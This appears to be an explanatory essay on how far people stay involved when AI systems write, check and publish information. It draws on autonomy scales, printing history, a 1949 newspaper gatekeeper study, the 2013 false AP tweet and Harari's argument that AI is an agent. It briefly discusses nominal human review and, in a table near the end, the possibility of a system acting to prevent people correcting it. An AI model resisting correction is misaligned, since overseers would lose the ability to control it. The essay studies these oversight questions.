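# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous AI pipelines for producing, checking and distributing information

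## The steps of an information pipeline and the places a person can hold in it

An information pipeline is a chain of steps that carries material from a source to a reader, where each step uses the output of the one before. Newspapers, scientific journals, encyclopaedias and press offices run pipelines. The printing press and the internet made copying and delivery much faster, but people still did most of the writing and judging. AI systems can now write, check, revise and publish a text, and a few AI-run outlets, such as Redazione Zero, publish with little or no human review.

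An information pipeline has four steps. Generation makes a new item, such as an article, image, program or proof. Evaluation judges whether the item is true, good or fit to release. Revision changes the item in response to that judgement. Distribution releases the item and determines who sees it.

### One news item from source to reader

Suppose a water company posts a notice telling one district of a town to boil its tap water. In a newsroom with people at every step, a reporter reads the notice, calls the company and writes 300 words. An editor notices that the reporter has described the water as contaminated, when the company has only ordered a precaution, and has left out how many homes the order covers. The reporter calls the company again and fixes both problems. A homepage editor then puts the story at the top of the site and sends an alert only to phones in the district.

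The same pipeline can run with an AI system at every step. A program checks the company's website each minute and passes the new notice to a language model, which drafts the 300 words. A second model is told to list every statement in the draft that the notice does not support, and it flags the word "contaminated". The first model rewrites the sentence. A third system writes the headline, posts the story and sends the alert. This might take two minutes, at any hour of the night. The number of homes may well stay missing, because the notice does not contain it and no one has telephoned to ask. Comparing a draft with its source catches statements the source does not support, but it does not correct errors or omissions in the source itself. The reporter's second phone call helped with those, so it mattered more than it seemed to.

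### Language models, agents and chains of agents

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. It can produce an article, a summary or computer code by adding one likely piece after another. Developers train the model on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can work at several steps of a pipeline because it can be instructed to write a report of a notice or to list the errors in a report. A language model acts as an AI judge when it scores, compares or approves the output of a model or a person.

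A language model on its own only returns text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search, a program that runs code, or an account on a publishing system. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there until the task ends or reaches a limit.

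Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among the leading developers. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. This ambiguity has practical consequences. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects the word altogether, arguing that machines lack forethought and intention. Engineers mostly use the word without settling whether machines have either.

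Chaining agents means giving the output of one to another. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes a pattern for programmers in which one model call writes a response, a second evaluates it and gives feedback, and the two repeat in a loop. The pattern works best when the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the result. Longer jobs also call for a planner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a design that divides planning, generation and evaluation among separate agents to keep the work coherent over sessions of several hours.

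Anthropic reports that earlier attempts with better prompts and a simpler set-up had stopped improving, and that before an evaluator could grade results reliably, "and with taste", its designer had to write criteria that made subjective judgements gradable. Turning this set-up into a publishing pipeline would take only one more agent at the end, with a login to the website. One agent would then write, another criticise and a third publish, and a person's judgement would enter through the criteria, which are written once and applied to every item afterwards.

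### Bottlenecks

The bottleneck of a pipeline is its slowest step, which limits how much the whole can put out. Take a newsroom whose reporters write 12 stories a day, whose single editor can read 10, and whose website can post 500. It publishes

min(12, 10, 500) = 10 stories a day.

If a language model lets the reporters write ten times faster, they produce 120 stories a day instead of 12, but the newsroom still publishes 10 because the editor can't edit any more than that. The backlog of unread drafts grows by 110 a day instead of 2. Formal models of overloaded reviewers start from this arithmetic. Output rises only if editing speeds up too. It would double if the editor could handle 20 stories a day, and editing would have to be twelve times faster for the newsroom to publish all 120.

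Those 10 stories are the editor's review capacity, the number of items a person or team can check with understanding in a given time. Clicking "approve" 120 times a day does not raise an editor's review capacity, because only items checked with understanding count. A nominal review is the formal approval of an item by someone who has not understood it.

Anthropic reports that the number of changes merged into its shared code each day grew more than tenfold, and that source control, the system that records and combines those changes, became its biggest development bottleneck. The company moved to a version-control system of its own in five months. A bottleneck caused by an editor's reading speed is harder to remove than one caused by software. A publisher whose editors can't keep up with the drafts can hire more editors, have them read only a sample, hand the evaluation to an AI judge, or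 release the drafts unread. All but the first of these change what the human editor does.

### Early statements of the problem

People worried about machines acting too fast for their supervisors long before machines could write. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that they may not understand it until after it has finished its task, so their criticism has no effect "until long after it is relevant".

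Wiener also thought that a stop button was not enough. Human control works by feedback, and a person who lacks information cannot tell when to press the button. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his body. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory may have full power to halt production and still go bankrupt if he learns six months too late that the bottles are unsaleable. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His evidence was slight. It consisted of checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, along with fables and analogies. Still, his argument requires only that the machine be faster than the person, not cleverer.

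J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, was more hopeful that same spring. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and do the evaluating, while computers do the "routinizable" work in between. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He acknowledged that he was the only person in the sample.

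Licklider expected the partnership to end eventually. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and it might be 10 years or 500 before machines did most of the thinking alone. He also saw people in a less flattering role in the large control systems of the 1950s, where operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

Licklider and Wiener both saw the mismatch in speed between people and computers but drew different lessons from it. Licklider thought a computer was too fast and too costly to wait for one person's thoughts, so many people should share it. When an editor supervises a dozen agents, many fast machines share one slow person instead, and Wiener's account fits that situation better.

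Neither of them offered a way to describe the cases between full human control and none. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale of automation that covers these cases. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person what it is about to do, in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in whether it reports to the person always, only on request, or only if its own program selects the event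 for reporting. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a pipeline, because a story that would wait if an overworked editor did nothing now goes out. Endsley and Kiris drew a similar line in 1995 between "consensual" automation, where the system acts once the human agrees, and "monitored" automation, where the human can only veto. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises their scheme in its work on aviation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to the levels that researchers now apply to AI agents.

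### In, on and out of the loop

Everyday discussion uses three positions instead of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. A human in the loop must approve each item or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a running system and can stop or correct it, but does not approve each item. When the human is out of the loop, no one sees items before release, though people may set the rules and handle complaints. You can tell which position someone holds by asking who approves each item, who can stop the system, and who answers for errors afterwards.

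| Position | Who approves each item? | Who can stop the system? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person, before release | That person, by withholding approval | The approver and the publisher |
| On the loop | No person; perhaps an AI judge | A person watching it run | The supervisor and the publisher |
| Out of the loop | No person; perhaps an AI judge | The owner, usually after a complaint | The publisher and whoever set the rules |

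A system can do well on one of the three questions and badly on another, which is a reason to ask them all. It may have an excellent off-switch but no records showing who caused a mistake. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility, auditability and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. The last column of the table changes much less than the others because a publisher can hand approval to software, but software cannot pay damages, lose its job or apologise to a reader at any loss to itself.

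*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a finer division of the user's role, into operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its example is an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI, with the same model and tools in every case. When the user is an operator, the user runs the project, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. When the user is an approver, the agent chooses its own sources and data and consults the user only for things such as a password or approval of the report's format. When the user is an observer, the agent produces the entire report alone, though the user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

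The agent's ability is the same in each case, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to run without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can still stop to ask before every action. They also propose measuring ability and autonomy separately, by running an agent first with no help and then with increasing help until it passes a set threshold.

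The approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme signs off only on blockers and consequential actions, and so reviews less than a human in the loop who sees every item. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will slide into "meaningless rubber stamping". They also define a "user" as someone who may be another AI agent, so a publishing pipeline could have an approver at every step without involving any people.

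Leaving people out of a step may make sense when the material is too complex for them to follow. Feng and colleagues note that a user's corrections might then introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. In most cases, though, they think the risks of the observer arrangement may outweigh its benefits, because simple errors compound over many steps with nobody there to catch them. Whether a given newsroom or journal handles material that complex is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for spelling, arithmetic and libel.

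### A position for each step

A person can hold one position at one step of a pipeline and another at the next. On many social media platforms, people write the posts, software screens them for banned material, people hear the appeals, and a ranking program chooses what each reader sees. Asking whether that pipeline is autonomous makes little sense without specifying a step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) took a similar view in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, where they asked which functions of a system people should automate, and how far. They distinguished four functions, each of which could be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels of the original scale more seriously than expected.

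WPN News, a news service now in operation, has this mixed character. As Banafea (2026) describes it in *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence*, the service collects articles from other outlets, uses language models to interpret them, groups those about the same event into a lasting "story", and produces the headlines, summaries and rankings. In one example from January 2026, articles from seven news organisations arrived over three days. The system opened a story once it had enough related reporting, then attached the earlier articles to it. People set the goals, limits and operating settings, but they do not choose individual headlines, summaries or rankings at publication time.

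The human is therefore out of the loop at those steps, though the whole service depends on reporting that other organisations had already done. Banafea writes from the designer's perspective, and the example shows the grouping of articles on a single topic. It is good evidence that such a pipeline can run, but it includes no error rate for the summaries, so it is weak evidence of how well the pipeline works.

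Even at a step where no person acts, someone may keep the power to change how the step works. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes who executes a decision from who is allowed to change how the system makes it. The paper is about the software inside computer systems, where a trained model may choose which data to discard from memory millions of times a day. Tan does not count this as autonomy if the model cannot change its own rule. An AI system is autonomous in Tan's sense when it is allowed to retune its settings, rewrite its code or, at the highest level, redesign the whole system. Even then, under Tan's definition, people decide the system's purpose and what counts as "correct".

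The same distinction applies to two news outlets that a reader could not tell apart. At the first, software ranks stories by a rule that an editor wrote and can change. At the second, an agent also rewrites the rule whenever readership falls. No person approves the rankings at either outlet, but only the first still has a person who chooses what the ranking is for and how it works.

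## Historical evidence: what print, broadcasting and the internet left to people

Printing cut the cost of copies, the telegraph carried news between cities in minutes, radio reached a whole country at once, and the internet let almost anyone publish. People still did nearly all the choosing and checking until the late 1990s, when search engines, and later social media platforms, began using software to do much of the choosing.

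### Printing after 1450

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450. Before then, a copyist could write about 3,000 words of plain text a day, so one Bible took 136 days, according to estimates collected by Our World in Data. The same collection reports that in Florence in 1483, the Ripoli press charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Each printed copy therefore cost about 1/340 as much as a handwritten one.

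The price that book buyers paid fell much less. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) reports that the real price of books dropped by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then declined more slowly for three centuries. By 1500 printers had worked in 205 of the 1,811 European cities in his data, and the British Library's catalogue of books from those fifty years has 27,873 entries. Competition among printers also lowered prices. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports a later finding by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold that even one additional printer in a city brought book prices down by 25 per cent within a decade.

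Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. The historians behind the data estimated manuscript output from a sample of surviving manuscripts and a long series of correction factors, and printed output by multiplying the number of titles in library catalogues by a cautious guess at the size of a print run. The increase is far too large for errors in these estimates to explain, but the exact doubling times could easily be wrong.

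Moving books remained expensive. Dittmar cites contracts in which a journey of about 360 kilometres added 20 per cent to the price, and a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, for which carriage and insurance cost 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages. When people in Strasbourg wanted a book from Wittenberg, a local printer more often reprinted it than imported it. So texts spread across Europe partly through the separate decisions of printers. Each had to pay for paper and labour before selling a copy, and was judging whether the book would sell rather than whether it was true.

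### Correctors, licensers and errata

Printing houses employed people called correctors to read proofs and prepare texts. Grafton (2011), in *Humanists with Inky Fingers*, describes a chart, published in 1577 by the Basel scholar Theodor Zwinger, that divides a printing house's staff into "mechanical" workers, who set the type and printed the pages, and "theoretical" workers, the correctors. A corrector read every leaf three times, twice against the original copy and once against the second corrected proof. The work brought little money or respect, and often made authors furious. Correctors were using their own deletion sign by 1475, but the first manual for the trade did not appear until 1608, more than 150 years after Gutenberg's press.

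Comparing a proof with the original text missed any errors in the original, as the AI check on the boil-water story did. Correctors and editors also changed the substance of texts, but not always to make them more accurate. When Daniel Heinsius edited the letters of the scholar Joseph Scaliger in 1627, he tidied the Latin and replaced the names of people Scaliger had insulted with asterisks. Where Scaliger had blamed his high tax bill on a conspiracy of the professors, Heinsius removed the word "professors". These changes made the letters more polite but slightly less accurate as a record of what Scaliger wrote. Grafton regards such editing as normal for the period.

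In many places an official also had to approve a book before it was printed. England's Licensing Act of 1662 required this until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695. A licenser was a human in the loop in the strict sense. But licensers mainly looked for heresy, sedition and libel, and were unlikely to block a false book that offended nobody in power.

Errors were harder to correct once the printed sheets had left the shop. A scribe could scrape a mistake off the parchment with a knife, but a printer had hundreds of copies to correct. The usual remedy, according to Gonville & Caius College's *Errata*, was a printed leaf that listed the known errors and asked readers to "amend with thy pen". Some readers did. Folger Shakespeare Library's *correcting mistakes* shows a book by the poet Richard Flecknoe whose owner made corrections from the errata list by hand but never inserted the publisher's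 replacement leaf. Charles I went further and ordered the burning of every copy of the "Wicked Bible", whose seventh commandment reads "Thou shalt commit adultery", but about 11 copies survive.

### The *Malleus Maleficarum*

The *Malleus Maleficarum* shows how badly this arrangement could fail. It was a handbook on witches, with instructions for trying and executing them, by the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer and, to a disputed extent, the theologian Jacob Sprenger. In 1485 Kramer had charged eight women in Innsbruck with sorcery, but the local bishop intervened, let the case lapse, and told him the following February to leave the diocese. Within about a year Kramer's book was on sale. The bishop could stop an inquisition in his own diocese, but he had no say over magistrates elsewhere who bought a copy.

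Later editions opened with two impressive endorsements. Mackay, who translated the book as *The Hammer of Witches*, explains how each came about. One was a papal bull (an official letter from the pope) of 1484, whose account of the witches' crimes was copied almost word for word from the inquisitors' own petition. The pope presumably had no independent knowledge of the matter, so this looks much like nominal review. The other was an approval by theologians at Cologne, dated 19 May 1487, by which time the printer had been sending out copies since at least February.

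The Cologne theologians had read the book, however, and most of them seem to have agreed with it. Their approval is better described as a case of correlated errors, mistakes that a checker misses because the writer and checker tend to share them. The theologians believed in witches for many of the same reasons Kramer did, so their approval gave the book authority without testing it much.

Printers issued more than two dozen editions of the *Malleus Maleficarum* by 1620. European courts executed roughly 45,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750, and Mackay gives the book a major role in this. It is hard to say how many of these deaths would have happened without it, because trials had begun earlier and historians also blame religious conflict and weak control over local courts. The evidence that print spread the book's false claims about witchcraft is much firmer than any estimate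 of the harm. People wrote the book, approved it, chose to reprint it and acted on it, and the press made the reprints affordable.

### One editor and three news wires

The telegraph let news travel faster than a horse or a train. News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) used it to sell the same reports to many newspapers. By the 1940s even a small daily received far more copy than it could print, so someone had to discard most of it.

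David Manning White, a journalism researcher, asked one such person to keep everything he rejected for a week in February 1949. White published the results in 1950 and reprinted them with a new introduction as *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964). He called the man "Mr. Gates". Mr. Gates was in his forties, had about 25 years' experience, and chose national and international news from three agencies for a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of 30,000. At one o'clock each morning, when his pages were finished, he went back through the box of rejected copy and wrote his reason on each piece, if he could remember it.

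Mr. Gates received about 12,000 column inches of copy that week (White's text has 12,400 and his table 11,910) and used 1,297, about a tenth. On 9 February alone he rejected 247 dispatches. Of the 1,333 reasons White counted, 640 were some version of "no space", and the proportion rose as the evening went on and the pages filled. In another 423, he dismissed the story as unworthy of print, with notes such as "not interesting", "slop" and "he's too Red". Few notes concerned whether a report was true. The closest were 16 marked "Propaganda", 18 marked "B.S." and 48 on stories he was holding for later information.

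White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective". Mr. Gates, the editor he studied, admitted to disliking President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer. He also disliked the Catholic Church, which he described as a publicity-seeking minority, and said he gave it little help. Yet White's table also shows how much the news agencies had already decided. Mr. Gates rejected nine-tenths of their copy, but the mix of subjects he printed resembled the mix he received. National politics made up 14.5 per cent of what he received and 15.8 per cent of what he printed, and for international politics the figures were 15.1 and 13.6 per cent. Only human-interest stories fell much, from 35 per cent to 23.

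One man for one week is a small sample, and he was reconstructing his reasons hours later. Follow-up work by Walter Gieber, which White summarises, covered the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies and found them "passive", with no truly critical examination of the incoming news. Editors were therefore already in danger of becoming a formality when people still wrote all the copy they read. Mr. Gates at least seems to have got through his copy each night, and what limited him was the space on the page.

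### Broadcasting

Radio and television removed the need to print and deliver the news. Once a station is on the air, an additional listener or viewer costs it nothing, and everyone tuned in gets the news at the same time. But usable frequencies were scarce, so governments licensed stations. Airtime was also limited, and producers and editors still decided what to broadcast.

Live broadcasting also left less time for evaluation, because the audience hears an announcer's words as they are spoken. Listeners have no printed copy to correct by hand. The station can broadcast a correction, but some people who heard the error will have switched off by then.

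### Free publishing and automatic ranking

In Stratechery's *The AI Unbundling* (2022), the business analyst Ben Thompson divides the spread of an idea into creation, substantiation (putting the idea into words or pictures), duplication, distribution and consumption, and describes how these steps have separated over the history of communication. In speech they all happen together. Writing let people receive an idea without being present when someone expressed it, and printing separated duplication from creation. Newspapers then made their money from distribution, because they owned the presses and delivery routes and often had no local competitor. The internet removed the limit on how much could be published and made distribution free, and that business collapsed. Thompson argued that AI was now separating creation from substantiation, so that a person could have an idea and leave a machine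 to put it into words or pictures.

Thompson's account explains well why the money moved, but it has no step for evaluating what is published. Newspapers combined checking with distribution, because whoever owned the press also employed the editor and answered for what was printed. A blogger can publish without a press or an editor. Thompson expects the removal of each bottleneck to produce more good work and an even greater increase in "not so good" work, but he does not say who should tell them apart.

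Part of the answer was software. Google's founders published their PageRank method in 1998. It scores a web page by the links that point to it:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to page p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d, usually 0.85, is the chance that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. A page with a score of 0.02 and four links adds 0.85 × 0.02/4 = 0.00425 to the score of each page it links to. People had made most of the links for their own reasons, and PageRank combined their choices without analyzing the pages' content.

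Social media feeds, unlike search engines, choose material without a query from the user. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter and Instagram moved from newest-first to ranked feeds in 2016. A typical ranking program takes the posts a user could see, predicts how likely that user is to click on, share or comment on each one, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The score does not reflect whether a post is true unless the platform adds a separate measure for that.

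This was Mr. Gates's job, done separately for each of hundreds of millions of readers. People wrote the scoring rules and handled complaints, but nobody approved the selection that a particular user saw. Search engines had been ranking pages this way for about two decades before language models could write a fluent news story. Ranking left the items themselves intact, so a sceptical reader could look at the original. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) classes PageRank with the library card catalogue as a kind of index, which points the reader to a document that still has an author and an address.

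### The false Associated Press tweet of April 2013

Software could act on a news item as well as rank it. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers posted a message on the AP's Twitter account: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The account had 1.9 million followers, according to *Too Fast for the Market* (O'Rourke, 2013). The recent Boston Marathon bombing made the message easier to believe, and users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes.

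The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 145 points, or 1 per cent. The wider S&P 500 index lost more than $136 billion. Within minutes the AP's staff announced that someone had hacked the account. The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* reports that the market recovered about four minutes after the fall. The correction worked quickly, but it came after the selling. If a machine did the selling, then in Wiener's terms criticism arrived after the machine had done its task.

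That last point is less certain than many retellings suggest. Rogow (2013) wrote in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a program set off the fall by searching news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Yet two weeks after the event, regulators had still not identified the firm or firms responsible. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, describes the fall as computer-driven because of its speed. R&D World, reporting on the same research by the media scholar Tero Karppi, says more cautiously that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash, though many financial analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second.

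The speed of the selling is weaker evidence of automated trading than it may seem. A trader's charts in Brown's *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show the selling starting about two minutes after the tweet. A program scanning for keywords could have reacted in well under a second, and two minutes is enough time for a person to read one sentence and sell. But programs may have waited for retweets to build up, or followed the falling price after a few people sold. Brown's timing comes from a personal blog and may be inaccurate.

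The tweet very likely caused the fall, given the timing and the quick recovery. Automated trading probably made the fall steeper, but no one has shown how much of the selling was automatic or which programs did it. Gandel (2013) notes in *Tweet Retreat* that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted almost exactly this sequence a year earlier, with hackers, a fake story on a major outlet's site, and bots to spread it.

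Whatever the share, the episode is an early example of a chain in which an item could go from publication to action without a person checking it. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* notes that the trading programs worked as their designers intended. The designers had treated the AP's name as a substitute for evaluation, which was reasonable as long as the AP's editors controlled the account.

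### What the comparison supports

History can show which constraint a technology moved and what people built in response. Cheap copying gave correctors more work and made the errata leaf routine, newspapers added wire editors to handle the news wires, and free publishing led to ranking programs. Historical data can sometimes also be used to measure an effect. Dittmar found that cities with presses before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities, though they had grown no faster in the century before. Printers might have picked promising cities, so he also used distance from Mainz to test the association, and it held up. Presses reached cities near Mainz sooner because few people elsewhere knew the technique, and a city's distance from Mainz had no bearing on its growth before printing.

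Finding a result like that requires observing hundreds of cities, with and without the technology, for a hundred years. Even then, the result does not transfer easily to other settings, because most of the growth advantage came from ports, where merchants could make good use of printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Inland cities with presses gained little. Qadri and colleagues distinguish between effects that follow from a mechanism itself and effects that depend on circumstances. The press was bound to produce large numbers of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translators working in ordinary languages and princes willing to protect reformers.

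The historical record cannot show that the next change will follow the same course. It contains only a few cases, and the institutions that made print more reliable took generations to develop. In every case, people still wrote the material and judged whether it was true, because no machine could do either. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI differs in kind from print largely for this reason. The table shows who carried out each step under the earlier technologies and which parts became cheap.

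| Technology | Generation | Evaluation | Revision | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | People | Printers, correctors and licensers | By correctors before printing; by readers with pens afterwards | Copying became cheap; carriage stayed costly |
| News wires | People | Reporters, agency editors and newspaper editors | By later dispatches and later editions | Fast between newsrooms; an editor chose what readers got |
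| Broadcasting | People | Producers and editors, with little time when live | By later announcements | Extra listeners cost nothing; people set the schedule |
| Web publishing | People | Often only the author | Cheap at the source; copies elsewhere may stay wrong | Nearly free to anyone |
| Ranking algorithms | People | Software predicts interest; people review some items, often after complaints | Left to the author or publisher | Software chooses what each user sees |

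## The argument over whether AI is a new kind of information technology

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that every earlier technology, including the printing press, was a tool, but that AI is an agent. Some of his critics accept most of what he says AI systems do and object mainly to calling them agents. Only some conclusions about human oversight depend on whether "agent" is the right word.

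### From the printing press to chains of computers

Harari contrasts AI with the printing press. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book. The press's owner also decided what to print, whereas AI, Harari argues in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, "starts to decide which books to print".

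Harari sees the start of this in social media feeds. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, the transcript of a public conversation in October 2024, he points out that news editing was among the first jobs that companies automated. During his book tour, he told Johnson in *With "Nexus," Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment* that his "number one customer" was an algorithm, because human readers would follow it.

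In *Nexus* (2024), Harari argues that groups stay small when they rely on personal acquaintance, which links people in what he calls human-to-human chains. About 70,000 years ago, people also began to form human-to-story chains, in which strangers cooperate because they know the same story, as 1.4 billion Catholics do today. Every new link in these chains needed a person, because a story cannot read another story or write a reply. Information can now pass directly between computers, which can do both. In a review of the book, *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, Ball (2024) describes this as humans no longer being essential at every step of the chain.

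In a hypothetical example from Harari's *Nexus*, a computer writes a fake news story and posts it on social media. A second computer identifies the story as fake, deletes it and warns other computers to block it. A third treats this activity as a sign of a coming political crisis and sells risky shares. Other trading programs react by selling too, and the market falls. The sequence could take seconds. The selling resembles the usual account of how the market fell after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013.

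Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) quotes a case from Harari's book in which Iran enforces its headscarf law with a system that texts warnings within seconds, without human review. Harari's most ordinary example is an email. Someone too busy to write a polite refusal asks ChatGPT for one and gets a page full of compliments. The recipient, too busy to read it, asks ChatGPT for the main point and learns that it is a refusal. The message gets through in this case, but a condition attached to the refusal, such as "not before June", could be lost, and neither person would notice because neither has read the page.

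Harari also gives a reason to expect trouble when writing becomes easy. A truthful history of Rome takes years of work in Latin, Greek and archaeology, while a fictional one can be made up without research. The truth is also often complicated and unwelcome. He therefore expects fiction to crowd out the truth in a flood of information unless newspapers, courts and universities pay for the work of finding it. His argument would weaken if AI made checking easier as quickly as it made writing easier. So far that has happened unevenly. Software can compare a draft with its source in seconds, but people still have to excavate the inscriptions that historians use as evidence.

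### What "agent" means to Harari

For Harari, an agent makes decisions, invents ideas, and learns and changes by itself. He does not think an agent needs feelings. He explained to Johnson that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and solve problems along the way, while consciousness is the ability to feel things such as pain and love. A chess program is intelligent but, as far as he can see, not conscious.

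The argument depends largely on what "by itself" means. Harari's best-developed example is the social media feed. Companies set the goal of increasing engagement, and their programs found by trial and error on millions of users that outrage increased it. Software that finds its own way to reach a goal set by people can surprise those who built it, but this is much less than having purposes of its own.

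Harari sometimes makes a stronger claim. At Davos in January 2026, he repeated that AI is an agent capable of learning and creativity, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Marr's *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* quotes Harari's comparison of AI to a knife that can decide for itself "whether to cut salad or to commit murder". This comparison implies that AI can choose between goals, which the feed example does not support.

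Harari's evidence that AI can produce new ideas is better. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, using a move that commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on millions of positions from human games, so Harari is wrong to say that it learned without human help beyond the rules, though this is true of its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The move was still new to people who had spent their lives on the game.

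### The reply that AI is a tool

Margaryan sorts talk about AI into three framings: competitor, collaborator and tool. Harari's remarks belong to the first. Margaryan also rejects the second, arguing that collaborators need comparable capacities for intention and moral responsibility. Margaryan places the phrase "human in the loop" in the collaborator framing, and the alternative is a person at the helm who uses the machine for their own purposes.

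On this view an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, terms that closely match the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. Roughly, an agent forms intentions, anticipates their consequences, regulates its conduct against its own standards, and can examine its own thoughts and motives. A reviewer of Harari's book in Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* makes the objection more simply, arguing that AI depends on goals that people set and that, without something to maximise, it is about as useful as a computer showing its screensaver.

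The reviewer is right that people supply the starting goals, but an editor also gives a junior reporter an assignment, and that doesn't make the reporter a tool. Margaryan's four conditions are more demanding, but they are hard to apply. A coding agent can write a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, which looks like forethought and self-correction from the outside. Margaryan holds that current machines lack real forethought and self-correction, but proposes no test to distinguish them from the appearance. Harari's definition requires only the outward ability, so he and Margaryan could both be right by their own definitions.

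### Agency is one question, the missing person is another

Whether a system is an agent and whether a step runs without a person are separate facts, and they affect conclusions about oversight differently. If Margaryan is right and every program in the automated boil-water pipeline is a tool, the alert still reaches phones two minutes after the notice appears, and no person has read it. If Harari is right, an agent wrote the story, but a publisher can still require an editor to approve it before it goes out.

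| Conclusion about oversight | Does it require AI to be an agent? | Does it require a step with no person? |
|---|---|---|
| An error can reach readers before anyone at the publisher has seen it | No | Yes |
| The company running the system should answer for its output | No | No |
| The system may reach its goal by means its designers did not foresee | Only in Harari's sense of finding its own means | No, though a person approving each step may catch it |
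| The system may act to prevent people from correcting it | It must at least pursue goals that the correction would frustrate | No |
| The system itself can deserve blame | Yes, in something like Margaryan's sense | No |

A newsroom deciding whether to let software publish overnight can get most of its answer from the first two rows, without having to define forethought.

The second row also shows why opponents in this dispute can agree about responsibility. Harari wants companies to be liable for what their algorithms promote, though he is very wary of making them censor what users write. Margaryan, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, argues that when people treat machines as having agency, that agency passes to whoever designs and controls the machines. Harari thinks AI is an agent and Margaryan thinks it is a tool, but both hold the company responsible. Harari's other proposal, a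 ban on "counterfeit humans" modelled on the ban on counterfeit money, does not depend on AI being an agent either, because even a very simple bot can deceive a reader.

### Large models beside markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, that large models should be compared with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. In their view, large models, like these earlier technologies, let people use knowledge that other people have gathered.

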